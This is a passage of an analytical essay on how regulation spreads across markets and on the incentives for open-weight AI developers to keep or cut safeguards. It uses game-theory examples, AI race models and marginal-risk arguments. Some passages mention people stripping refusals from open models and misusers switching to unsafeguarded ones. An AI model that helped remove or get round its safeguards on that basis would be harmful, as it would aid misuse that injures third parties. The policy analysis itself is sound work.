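- The target of the rule can't move away. European shoppers stay in Europe wherever a company makes its phones, whereas investors can take their money elsewhere.
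- Divisibility is low, so a company can't cheaply make one version for the strict market and another for the rest.

The last condition comes down to a comparison of costs. Suppose that complying adds k to the cost of each unit, that the company sells q units a year outside the strict market, and that keeping a second, non-compliant version in production costs F a year. If customers elsewhere pay the same for either version, the company does better to sell the compliant one everywhere when

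kq < F

If cleaner exhaust adds $100 to the cost of a car and making a second version costs $50 million a year, a company saves money by making only the clean version unless it sells more than 500,000 cars a year where looser limits apply. A country with a very large market is therefore harder to influence, because manufacturers can afford to design for it separately. Even cars are partly divisible. Perkins and Neumayer note that manufacturers share engines across countries but usually fit each country's cars with a catalytic converter matched to that country's emission limits, since better converters cost much more.

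Product features do spread between markets, though. Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026) studied the American car market and call this "attribute propagation". They conclude that standard analyses can substantially understate a policy's full effect by leaving it out.

Two EU rules on the iPhone had different effects abroad. A 2022 directive required new phones to charge through a USB-C port by the end of 2024. Apple had long resisted a common charger, but from 2023 it put the port on every new iPhone model, in all countries. All five conditions held, and a second model with a different socket would have needed its own parts, production and stock. Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, required Apple to let other companies run app stores on its phones. Apple allowed this in March 2024, but only for users in the EU. The market and the company were the same, but this rule concerned software, which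 Apple could change in one region without changing it in others. Apple opened iPhones in Japan to rival app stores in December 2025, after Japan passed a similar law.

A rule can also fail because the activity it targets moves elsewhere. Sweden taxed share trading from 1984 to 1991, and Umlauf (1993) found that by 1990 more than half of the trading in Swedish shares had moved to London.

Even a large market can set its standards too high. Purnhagen and Wesseler (2026), in *The Icarus Effect in EU Law*, argue that if compliance is expensive and other markets are attractive enough, companies may redirect their trade or leave the EU, which would then lose some of the market power that its rules depend on. They see this risk in the EU's law against products linked to deforestation, because Europe buys a limited and falling share of several of the commodities involved.

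### Products and processes

Vogel's mechanism works best for product rules, which apply to what a company sells. An importing country can test a car's exhaust or the paint on a toy. Process rules apply to how a company makes its products, including how much its factory pollutes and how long its staff work, and compliance often leaves no trace in the product. A shirt from a factory that dumps its dye into a river may be identical to one from a factory that treats its waste water, and the importing country's inspectors seldom have the right to enter either factory.

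Product rules and process rules also create different incentives. A carmaker has to build a cleaner car to sell in California, but a foreign textile mill can sell its shirts there without treating its waste water. The mill's owner therefore never becomes a complying exporter who lobbies for stricter rules at home. Perkins and Neumayer found an upward pull for cars, but they consider the argument for a race to the bottom more persuasive for process rules.

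Trade law used to reinforce the difference. In 1991 a panel under GATT, the treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna caught with nets that also killed dolphins. The panel objected that the ban depended on how fishermen caught the tuna, not on the tuna itself. The WTO later became more permissive, and in 2001 it upheld a revised American ban on shrimp caught without adequate protection for sea turtles. But inspectors can't tell from the shrimp whether the catch harmed turtles, so a country enforcing such a ban needs certificates, observers on boats or help from the exporting government.

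A government can sometimes change how foreign producers make a product by regulating the product itself. Germany restricted certain chemicals in leather goods, and a laboratory can detect those chemicals in the finished leather. India, whose leading leather customer was Germany, then banned the import and production of those chemicals, according to a study by Tewari and Pillai that Perkins and Neumayer cite.

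A regulator can check some of an open-weight model's safeguards by downloading the model and testing whether it refuses harmful requests, or whether it lacks the knowledge that the developer says it filtered out. But the regulator needs access to the company to learn how thoroughly the developer tested the model before release, or how securely it stored the weights until then.

### Tests across countries and states

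Perkins and Neumayer's own study is the most direct test of the theory on cars. They took up to 147 countries, leaving out the rich ones and the whole EU, and graded each country's exhaust limits from 0 to 4 according to which of the EU's successive standards it matched. For each country, they then combined the grades of the countries to which it exported cars and car parts, giving more weight to larger export flows. Countries that had exported more to strict markets between 2003 and 2007 had stricter limits of their own in 2008. A rise of one standard deviation in this measure, roughly the typical gap between a country and the average, increased the odds of being one grade stricter by 90%. (That would turn a 50% chance into about 66%.)

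They also followed countries from 1993 to 2008 and compared each with its own past, which rules out explanations based on fixed national traits. Exports to strict markets still predicted stricter limits a year later. Openness to trade in general did not, so the effect depended on who was buying. Foreign investment in the car industry was also associated with stricter limits in 2008, but less strongly, and the link disappeared when the researchers controlled for general openness. There was no link in the comparison over time either, although the investment data for it were poor.

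The results fit Vogel's theory but do not show that exporters' lobbying was the cause. Perkins and Neumayer acknowledge that officials might copy the rules of their main customers, or tighten limits to prepare local manufacturers for foreign markets. Environmental groups may also find it easier to demand cleaner cars once a local factory is making them.

Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski (2006) looked for the same effect in ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management. A certified company has to write an environmental policy, set targets and pass an audit of its procedures, but the standard sets no limit on pollution. Using data from 108 countries over seven years, they found that trade encouraged companies to seek certification if their country's main export markets had already adopted the standard. In a second study (2007), they found that foreign investment also raised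 adoption when it came from countries where many companies were certified.

A certificate partly solves the inspection problem, since a buyer can ask for one without visiting the factory. But certificates may be unreliable. Perkins and Neumayer point to a growing body of research finding that private environmental codes typically do little or nothing to improve participants' environmental performance. This is a good reason to distinguish the spread of a label from the spread of the conduct it stands for.

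Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) made a similar distinction for labour rights. They scored 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002 on their union and collective bargaining laws, and on how well they respected those rights in practice. Countries whose export markets had strong legal protections tended to have stronger laws themselves, but the relationship was weaker for practice. One would expect this of a process rule, because a foreign buyer can read a labour law but can't easily see how a factory treats someone who tries to organise a union.

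Within the United States, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, asked whether other states follow California on pollution. They used each state's pollution control costs from 1977 to 1994 to test whether states measure themselves against one another, and found "at best a minor role for California". This limits how far Vogel's example generalises, but it doesn't contradict the theory, because a steel mill in Ohio can sell to California without meeting California's rules for steel mills. Ohio's industry therefore has no reason to push for the same rules in Ohio.

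### Shipping, where both pressures operate

The country whose flag a merchant ship flies is responsible for the ship's safety and its crew's working conditions, but the owner needn't come from that country. American owners began registering ships in Panama in the 1920s, partly to serve alcohol during Prohibition and partly to avoid American labour costs. Today Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage. Critics call such registrations flags of convenience. The incentives resemble those in Delaware. The owner chooses the flag and can change it with little more than paperwork, and the registry earns fees, while much of the harm from a badly run ship falls on its crew and the coasts it passes.

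The upward pressure on shipping standards comes from port inspections. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in the Paris Memorandum to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. Inspectors check a ship's certificates, equipment and crew, and can hold an unsafe ship in port until the owner repairs it. Repeated detentions can lead to a ban from the region's ports. The main safety and pollution treaties also forbid ports from favoring ships registered in countries that haven't signed, so an owner can't escape the rules by registering a ship in one of those countries.

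Port authorities have also given registries a reason to raise their standards. The Paris group ranks flags as white, grey or black according to how often it detains their ships, and uses the ranking to help decide how often to inspect each ship. A high-risk ship is normally inspected about every six months, and a low-risk one every two or three years. Since delays cost money, shipowners have reason to pay for a flag with a good record. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent years on the white list. Elizabeth DeSombre, in *Flagging Standards* (2006), calls the result a "race to the middle", in which registries that began with very low standards raised them to avoid exclusion, but seldom to the level of the strictest countries.

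Inspection works far better for equipment than for conduct at sea. Tankers used to wash out their tanks and discharge the oily water into the ocean, and early treaties limited how much oil they could release. Ronald Mitchell (1994) found that captains widely ignored these limits, which hardly anyone could check. Later rules required tankers to carry equipment that kept oil and ballast water apart or cleaned the tanks with crude oil. Inspectors in port could see whether a tanker had the equipment, and by the early 1990s nearly all tankers that needed it had installed it.

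Ports have little power over a ship that doesn't need to return. Since the end of 2018, the EU has required ships flying its members' flags to be scrapped at approved yards. Many owners switch to another flag, such as that of the Comoros or Palau, shortly before a ship's last voyage, then send it to a beach in South Asia where workers take it apart with little protection. Sanctions on Russian oil created a larger gap in enforcement after 2022. Hundreds of ageing tankers moved to lax registries such as Gabon's, and some sailed under the flags of countries that had never registered them. Most of their cargo went to India and China, so a ban from European ports was little threat.

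## When a developer gains by cutting safeguards

Few governments require built-in safeguards, so most developers can leave them out without moving to another jurisdiction. Whether they gain by doing so depends on what their rivals do and on who bears the harm. Economists and computer scientists study such choices with games, which are simplified descriptions of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others choose.

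### Two developers

Suppose two developers each publish an open-weight model and earn 100 from services around it, such as hosting. Safeguards cost 10. A developer that adds them while its rival doesn't also loses 15 in revenue to the rival, because refusals annoy some users and testing delays the release. Each model without safeguards costs each developer 10, since people who hear about its misuse trust all open-weight models less. It also causes an expected 40 of harm to third parties. These numbers are invented to help show which conditions matter. Each cell below gives the first developer's earnings, then the second's.

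| | Second developer adds safeguards | Second developer leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer adds safeguards** | 90, 90 | 65, 105 |
| **First developer leaves them out** | 105, 65 | 80, 80 |

If the rival adds safeguards, a developer earns 90 by adding them too and 105 by leaving them out. If the rival leaves them out, the developer earns 65 with safeguards and 80 without. Leaving them out earns 15 more either way, so both developers do so and earn 80, although each would earn 90 if both added them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a race to the bottom in the strict sense.

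The developer that cuts safeguards saves the 10 they cost and earns 15 more in revenue, but it loses 10 in trust. Its net gain is 15, while its rival loses 25 and third parties lose 40 as a result.

Some evidence supports the shared loss of trust. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes an experiment with 720 people, who thought worse of a chatbot, and of chatbots in general, after the chatbot behaved immorally. But the experiment measured attitudes, not sales, and the chatbot itself was at fault. When a criminal misuses a model, the public may blame the criminal, and other developers may lose very little.

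### When developers prefer to have no safeguards

Suppose the developers lose nothing. Two developers with safeguards still earn 90 each, but two without them now earn 100 each. If only one has safeguards, it earns 75 and its rival earns 115. Both developers still cut their safeguards, but this isn't a race to the bottom, because each earns 10 more than if both had kept them. Third parties lose 80, far more than the 20 that the developers gain together.

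*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes the same distinction. Competition can lead to a bad result for society whenever companies don't bear all the harm they cause, but the companies have a collective action problem only if they dislike the result too. A price war is the opposite case because it hurts the companies and helps their customers.

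More generally, let c be the cost of safeguards, s the revenue that a developer loses by adding them alone, and t the trust that each developer loses for every model without them. Cutting safeguards then pays

c + s − t

and both developers prefer a world with safeguards if 2t is greater than c. With the numbers above, they are in a race if t is between 5 and 25. Below 5, they would rather have no safeguards at all, and above 25, each would add them without any prompting.

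Developers in a race have a reason to ask for a rule that binds them all, or to set one up themselves. Askell and colleagues point to the American nuclear industry, whose Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects its members' plants. The institute has a better reputation than a similar programme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator backs it with sanctions. But if developers prefer no safeguards, an agreement among them won't help third parties, and someone else has to impose the rule.

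One could therefore look at what developers lobby for. A developer that asks for a binding rule on everyone, including itself, is behaving as though it were in a race. But lobbying is weak evidence. A large company may also support a rule because its smaller rivals can't afford to follow it, and a company may oppose a rule only because it is badly written.

### What would reverse the choice

In the original example, a developer gains 15 by cutting safeguards, and its model causes 40 in harm. The developer would keep the safeguards if it expected to pay for more than 37.5% of that harm. Without the shared loss of trust, it would gain 25 by cutting them, and the threshold would rise to 62.5%. The share it expects to pay has to account for victims who never sue and for damages that exceed the company's assets.

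Safeguards that attract customers would also change the result. The developer's saving of 10 equals its own loss of trust, so its whole gain from cutting safeguards comes from the 15 in revenue. If safeguards drive away no customers, the developer breaks even by cutting them, and if they attract any, it is better off keeping them. Resistance to hijacking might attract customers, but a refusal to help with a weapon probably wouldn't.

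A developer might also lose revenue if its model has no safeguards, for instance because hosting companies won't carry it or a large market bars it. In the example, this loss has to be more than 15 to outweigh the gain from cutting safeguards. The California effect therefore requires a strict market worth more than 15 to the developer, and a way to keep the model out of that market. Smaller pressures can together exceed 15. A developer that expects to pay for 20% of the harm and to lose 8 in revenue faces a total cost of 16.

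Penalties work only if someone enforces them. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), a company gains from complying with a safety rule when

uxz > c

where c is the cost of complying, u is the penalty, x is the share of users who adopt the product, and z is the share of regulators who do their job. In one of their calculations, the penalty is three times the cost of complying. If everyone adopts the product, more than a third of regulators must then enforce the rule. But in the basic version of the game, regulators always do better by not enforcing it, because enforcement costs them money and they receive the same funding anyway.

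Alalawi and colleagues found that when enforcement is inexpensive, users can keep companies from cutting safeguards by refusing products whose regulator has a bad record. Regulators then have to earn users' trust, and companies have to comply. This depends on the harm falling on users, as it does in their game. But someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack won't boycott it for lacking safeguards.

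### Trust and repeated releases

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate: it is confident that the others will cooperate, it gains a lot if they all do, it loses little if it cooperates alone, it gains little by exploiting the others, and it loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

Confidence alone does nothing in the two-developer example, because cutting pays 15 more even if the rival is certain to add safeguards. It starts to matter once the other conditions improve. Suppose customers avoid a developer that is alone in cutting safeguards, so that it earns 85 instead of 105. If p is the probability that the rival adds safeguards, a developer does better by adding them when

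90p + 65(1 − p) > 85p + 80(1 − p)

This is true when p is above 75%. Two developers would now both add safeguards if they trusted each other, and both leave them out if they didn't. Public commitments or shared testing could therefore help, whereas in the original example developers would have no incentive to follow through.

Developers also release new models repeatedly, so cutting safeguards now can hurt them later. Suppose each adds safeguards as long as the other does, and drops them for good if the other ever drops them. A developer that cuts earns 105 once and 80 in every later round, instead of 90 each time. It does better to keep its safeguards if it values each round at least 60% as much as the one before. But this arrangement works only if the two developers notice each other's cuts, and a third developer that ignores it can break it. It also fails if both would rather have no safeguards,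 because the threatened punishment would then benefit them.

### Races with a finish line

The best-known formal treatment of AI competition is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so when μ is high, skill matters more than reducing safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

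Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth se to it. On the other hand, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, with n teams in the race. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety, if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams make it 80%. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

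Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk. In the first case, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if each team knows its own capability, or if both teams' capabilities are public. When they are public, for example, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, spread the race over many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost and advances one step per round. An unsafe one pays nothing and advances s steps, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. When a large prize is close, developers are collectively better off being safe if

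p > 1 − 1/s

However, developers who copy whoever is earning more tend to settle on safety only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers choose to be unsafe although they would all do better by being safe. Regulation helps in this zone. It isn't needed above 78%, and they argue that below 33% it would do harm by slowing everyone down. The zone widens as the number of developers grows. When the prize is far off, developers can instead be more cautious than is good for them.

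The advice against regulating at low risk depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. The setback hits the unsafe developer or, in a variant, is shared among those in the race. A developer whose model harms only outsiders therefore has a low p in this game, however much damage the model does. Its position is like that of the two developers who prefer earning 100 without safeguards to 90 with them, so the game gives no reason to leave it unregulated.

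In an experiment with a similar game, people chose each round between advancing 1 step safely and advancing 1.5 steps unsafely, which added to the risk of a setback. The leader after a hidden number of rounds won a prize. Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found that players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and that they responded to their opponent's previous move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with language models, which followed more extreme policies than people did, so they may be poor stand-ins for company executives. The finding about falling behind may apply to open-weight developers, who usually trail closed ones, but a player in an experiment has much less at stake than a company.

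### How much of the problem is rivalry?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate rivalry from the risk that labs impose on one another. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them, and the lab that arrives first has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. In this game, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard, a measure of accumulated risk, by at least

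Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later earnings, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Under a common rule for all labs, the threshold is r. A lab acting alone bears 1/N of the hazard that its speed adds, so this part of its threshold rises from r to Nr. The rest of its threshold comes from the contest for the prize.

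In Gan's example of three labs, the threshold is 8.3% for a racing lab and 0.25% under a common rule, and the contest accounts for 7.5 points of the difference. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if the labs race and 6% under the common rule. Removing only the contest lowers the 75% to 12%, while making each lab bear its full hazard but keeping the contest lowers it to 33%. These figures come from an imagined scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the speed the scenario assumed. They show how the two forces multiply each other, but they don't measure how strong either is in the real industry.

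Two other results bear on safeguards. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only partly, so slowing alone achieves much less than a common rule would. When every lab must use 25% of its computing for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing faster. A safeguard requirement can therefore lose some of its benefit if it leaves the reward for speed unchanged.

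Gan counts only losses to the labs. The risk the labs impose on each other corresponds to the shared loss of trust in the two-developer example, not to the 40 of harm to third parties. If Gan had counted outside losses, the common rule that is best for the labs would probably have been too lax for everyone else.

### Companies that build on a model

Many people use AI through a company that has adapted another firm's model, and a rule for one firm can change what the other does. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a general-purpose developer brings a model to some level of safety, and a specialist then improves it for its own customers. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms split the revenue.

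With revenue split evenly and the other constants set to 1, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already does, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. Safety falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises from about 0.188 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from 0.188 to almost nothing. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in their basic game, some weak rule of this kind lowers safety however the firms split the revenue, as long as both get some.

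Rules for both firms can do much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Both firms would like to agree to these levels, but without a rule each would gain by investing less than it promised.

The backfiring may depend on how Laufer and colleagues built their game. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled several competing specialists, made different assumptions about costs and found no such effect. Minimum standards raised safety or left it unchanged, although very strict ones could drive firms out of the market. Competition generally led the specialists to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profits. The developer, however, could invest too little, because it didn't receive the full value of its safety work to the specialists.

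Both games concern safety that customers pay for. Tsoy gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The finding about competition therefore doesn't extend to harm to third parties.

### When the download is free

Free downloads remove the income that these two games depend on. If the developer in Laufer and colleagues' game gets no share of the revenue, it invests nothing in safety, with or without a rule for specialists, so the rule can't backfire by making it invest less. In Tsoy's game, a developer that can't charge for access does no safety training beyond the baseline, and the specialists have to do the extra training themselves.

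This may work fairly well for safeguards that protect the customer, since a bank, for example, can train its own copy of an open-weight model to resist hijacking. It doesn't work for harm to third parties, because the bank's rules don't apply to a criminal who downloads the same weights.

Many developers of free models earn something from them through hosting, consulting or publicity for a stronger closed model. The two-developer example still applies if these earnings depend on how many people use the model. Free downloads may raise the 15 that a developer loses by being the only one to add safeguards, since a user who dislikes a refusal can switch models for free. If wider use brings the developer no benefit, the 15 disappears, and cutting safeguards only breaks even as long as the loss of trust remains.

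The results about races to a finish line apply less well to open-weight models. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner, but many open-weight models are in use at once, and a misuser can choose the least protected. Askell and colleagues assume that whoever comes first gains at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that latecomers often do better. A latecomer can also download the leader's weights and study them, which should reduce the advantage further. Still, a developer with more to gain from speed has more reason to skip a month of testing.

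Gan also concluded, more surprisingly, that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research because that research would advance them all. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this, since labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish. Open weights are also only part of what a lab knows. More importantly, the game leaves out people who download a model to misuse it, so openness could ease the race between developers and still increase the harm to everyone else.

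*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) most closely models the situation of an open-weight developer. In its game, a developer that opens its model gives up licence fees but gains reputation. A regulator sets a threshold for how open a model must be, and developers whose models fall below it pay a penalty. The penalty could represent the paperwork from which the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models.

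The rule can have three results. If the threshold is demanding and the penalty is small, the developer keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both the developer and the specialists worse off. If the original model is weak, the rule can benefit both, because specialists improve an open model enough to increase the revenue they share with the developer. If the original model is strong, the rule can still make the developer open it, but the specialists gain at the developer's expense.

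A reward for openness can still change a developer's decision when the download is free, because the game already allows for free downloads. But Qiu and colleagues leave out safety risks and competition between several developers. A government that rewards openness without asking about safeguards may lead a developer to drop its service-level protections without replacing them. It could instead reserve the exemption for open models with adequate built-in safeguards. In the two-developer example, each developer would then keep those safeguards if the exemption were worth more than 15.

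## How one unsafeguarded release affects the others

Published weights cannot be recalled or replaced for everyone who has them. By contrast, a state that regrets a lax company law can repeal it for every company chartered there, and a regulator can order a manufacturer to recall a faulty car. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer can get hosting sites to stop offering a model, but people who already have copies can keep using them and pass them on. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week anyone could download them through a file-sharing network.

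Harm from models also adds up differently from pollution. Each cleaner car makes a city's air slightly cleaner, however dirty the other cars are. But someone planning an attack needs only one model, and can pick whichever capable one has the weakest safeguards. The effect of one developer's safeguards therefore depends on what every other developer has released.

### The lowest stretch of the wall

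Protection against misuse is what economists call a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that this isn't always so. Under what he called the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution:

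X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here X is the amount the community gets and each x is one member's contribution. Imagine farmers on a low island who each maintain the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the neighbours have built. (Hirshleifer also described a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine.)

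Hirshleifer found that contributions fall less far short of the right amount under the weakest-link rule than when they simply add up. A farmer who lets his wall crumble can't rely on the others' walls, because his own fields flood too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed that people free-ride least under this rule and most under the best-shot rule.

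An AI developer that leaves out safeguards may lose some trust, but other people suffer most of the harm. The number of developers can also grow, since anyone with enough money and skill can publish a model. If each developer independently had a 90% chance of adding good safeguards, all of them would do so 35% of the time in a group of ten and 12% of the time in a group of twenty.

The rule needs one change for AI, because a misuser can ignore models that are too weak for the job. Suppose an attack requires a model of capability k. If model i has capability cᵢ and safeguards of strength sᵢ, the protection against that attack is

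P(k) = the lowest sᵢ among open-weight models with cᵢ ≥ k

This is the floor for capability k, which a new release can lower but not raise. The floor can still be high for attacks that need more capability than any weakly protected model has.

### Adding a third developer

In the two-developer example, safeguards cost 10, and a developer that had them lost another 15 in revenue if its rival didn't. For each model without safeguards, third parties suffered 40 of harm and every developer lost 10 in trust. Now suppose a third developer publishes an equally capable model and will never add safeguards. Each of the three models attracts people who would do 40 of harm with it. Every developer loses 10 in trust for each 40 of harm, whichever model the misusers end up using. The table shows what each of the first two developers earns and the total harm from all three models.

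| | First two add safeguards | First two leave them out |
|---|---|---|
| **No misuser switches models** | 65 each, harm 40 | 70 each, harm 120 |
| **Every misuser switches when refused** | 45 each, harm 120 | 70 each, harm 120 |

If no misusers switch to the third model, the first two developers each start from 100, pay 10 for safeguards, lose 15 in revenue to the third developer and lose 10 in trust, which leaves 65. Each ends up with 5 less than if it dropped its safeguards, but together their safeguards avert 80 of harm. If every misuser switches, the safeguards avert nothing, and the first two developers each lose 30 in trust instead of 10, which leaves 45.

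Without the third developer, an agreement to keep safeguards raised each developer's earnings from 80 to 90. Once the third developer is included, the same agreement costs each of the others 25 and protects nobody, so even a developer that cares about third parties as well as profit would have no reason to sign.

That is the extreme case. If a quarter of the misusers give up instead of switching, the first two developers' safeguards avert 20 of harm, which is as much as the safeguards cost. The case for safeguards against deliberate misuse therefore depends heavily on how many misusers switch. Safeguards against hijacking are different, because a bank whose AI agent resists hijacking stays protected whatever models other developers release.

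### The marginal-risk argument

Developers who publish weights often rely on similar reasoning. Spelled out, the marginal-risk argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer should judge a release by the difference it makes, and not by all the harm that people do with the model.
2. People who want to cause harm can already get most of the same help from other models, ordinary software or a web search.
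3. They would use those alternatives if this model didn't exist or refused to help them.
4. Existing defences, or new ones that are easy to add, can deal with most of the extra risk.
5. The benefits of publishing outweigh whatever risk remains.

The first premise is hard to reject outright. Few people would want to ban a chemistry textbook for containing information that a poisoner could also find in any library. The other four are factual claims that can hold for one kind of misuse but not another.

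Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for checking whether open models increase the risk of misuse. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst next assesses the evidence that open models add to the risk and how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties. When they applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found that six had left the analysis incomplete. They added that this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk.

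They also assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and there was no evidence yet of criminals succeeding with open models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made it much easier to produce such pictures of a specific person, and the victims had few good defences.

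The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, also used marginal risk in a report to the president in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

Both assessments date from 2024, and the judgement about security flaws rested on the explicit assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, which could change as open models improve. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their method doesn't settle whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

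### A baseline that moves

The result of a marginal-risk assessment depends on what the developer compares its model with. Kapoor and colleagues define existing risk as the risk without open models, so a developer following their steps can't excuse its own release by pointing to someone else's open model. Thinking Machines instead compared Inkling with the open-weight models already available. OpenAI's safety policy, discussed below, also considers what other companies have deployed.

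With the second kind of baseline, every release makes the next one easier to justify. Suppose each developer publishes only if its model raises the risk of some attack by no more than 5% over what existing models allow. Ten such releases in a row could raise the risk by up to 63%, and twenty by up to 165%, without any developer breaking its own rule or anyone deciding that the total was acceptable.

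Two developers can also use each other's releases to justify their own. If both publish equally dangerous models in the same month, withholding only one would not reduce the harm. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though withholding both models would prevent all the harm. Developers planning releases around the same time could avoid this by assessing their models together, but competitors rarely share their release plans.

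A regulator could stop the drift by fixing the baseline, such as by comparing every new model with what was available on a certain date. The assessment would then count all the risk added since that date, no matter which developer added it. But the regulator would eventually block models that make no practical difference, because people can already download something just as dangerous. A fixed baseline is better suited to a rule that has to cover every release, even though a moving one judges a single late release more accurately.

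### Do misusers switch?

The example above depended on the third premise. A well-funded group planning a cyberattack will compare models and choose the best one for its purposes, so another developer's refusals will hardly slow it down. Someone who asks a chatbot for help in a moment of anger may stop when it refuses. Others in between would switch models if it were easy.

Getting a model that doesn't refuse is often easy, because other people have already removed the refusals from many models and posted the results. Making fake sexual images, for example, once took some skill with Photoshop, but after someone publishes an image model adapted for the purpose, people with no expertise can use it. Kapoor and colleagues note that many image models run on a laptop or even a phone.

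Large language models need more hardware than that. Someone misusing one may have to rent computers or find a company that hosts the model, and either may leave a trail. Cost is less of an obstacle. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* At the developers' advertised rates, a long simulated attack on a computer network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models from Anthropic, $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The open models were less capable at this than the better Claude model, but anyone who found them good enough would save money by switching.

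People who misuse models impulsively are therefore probably more likely to give up than people planning attacks. This is a reason to keep cheap safeguards such as refusals even when unsafeguarded models are available. It is a weaker reason for expensive measures against competent attackers, who are the most likely to switch to an unsafeguarded model.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, contains a clause about competitors. It covers the case where another frontier developer releases a system of "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company defines High as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented new routes. If OpenAI can rigorously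 confirm such a release, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, but only if:

- it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

OpenAI says the last condition is there to avoid a race to the bottom, and it does prevent one kind of race. Suppose two companies have the same clause, and one lowers its safeguards to just above the other's. The other can't cite this as a reason to lower its own, because the first company's safeguards are still stronger. The two therefore can't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but a third company without such a clause can give both a reason to lower theirs. If that third company publishes weights with no safeguards at all,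 almost any safeguards would be more protective. Only the judgement about overall risk would then limit how far OpenAI can go, which is the marginal-risk argument again.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out. A less noticeable passage may matter as often in practice. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The three conditions don't apply to that decision, so a rival's release could influence it without OpenAI invoking the clause, although the company also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

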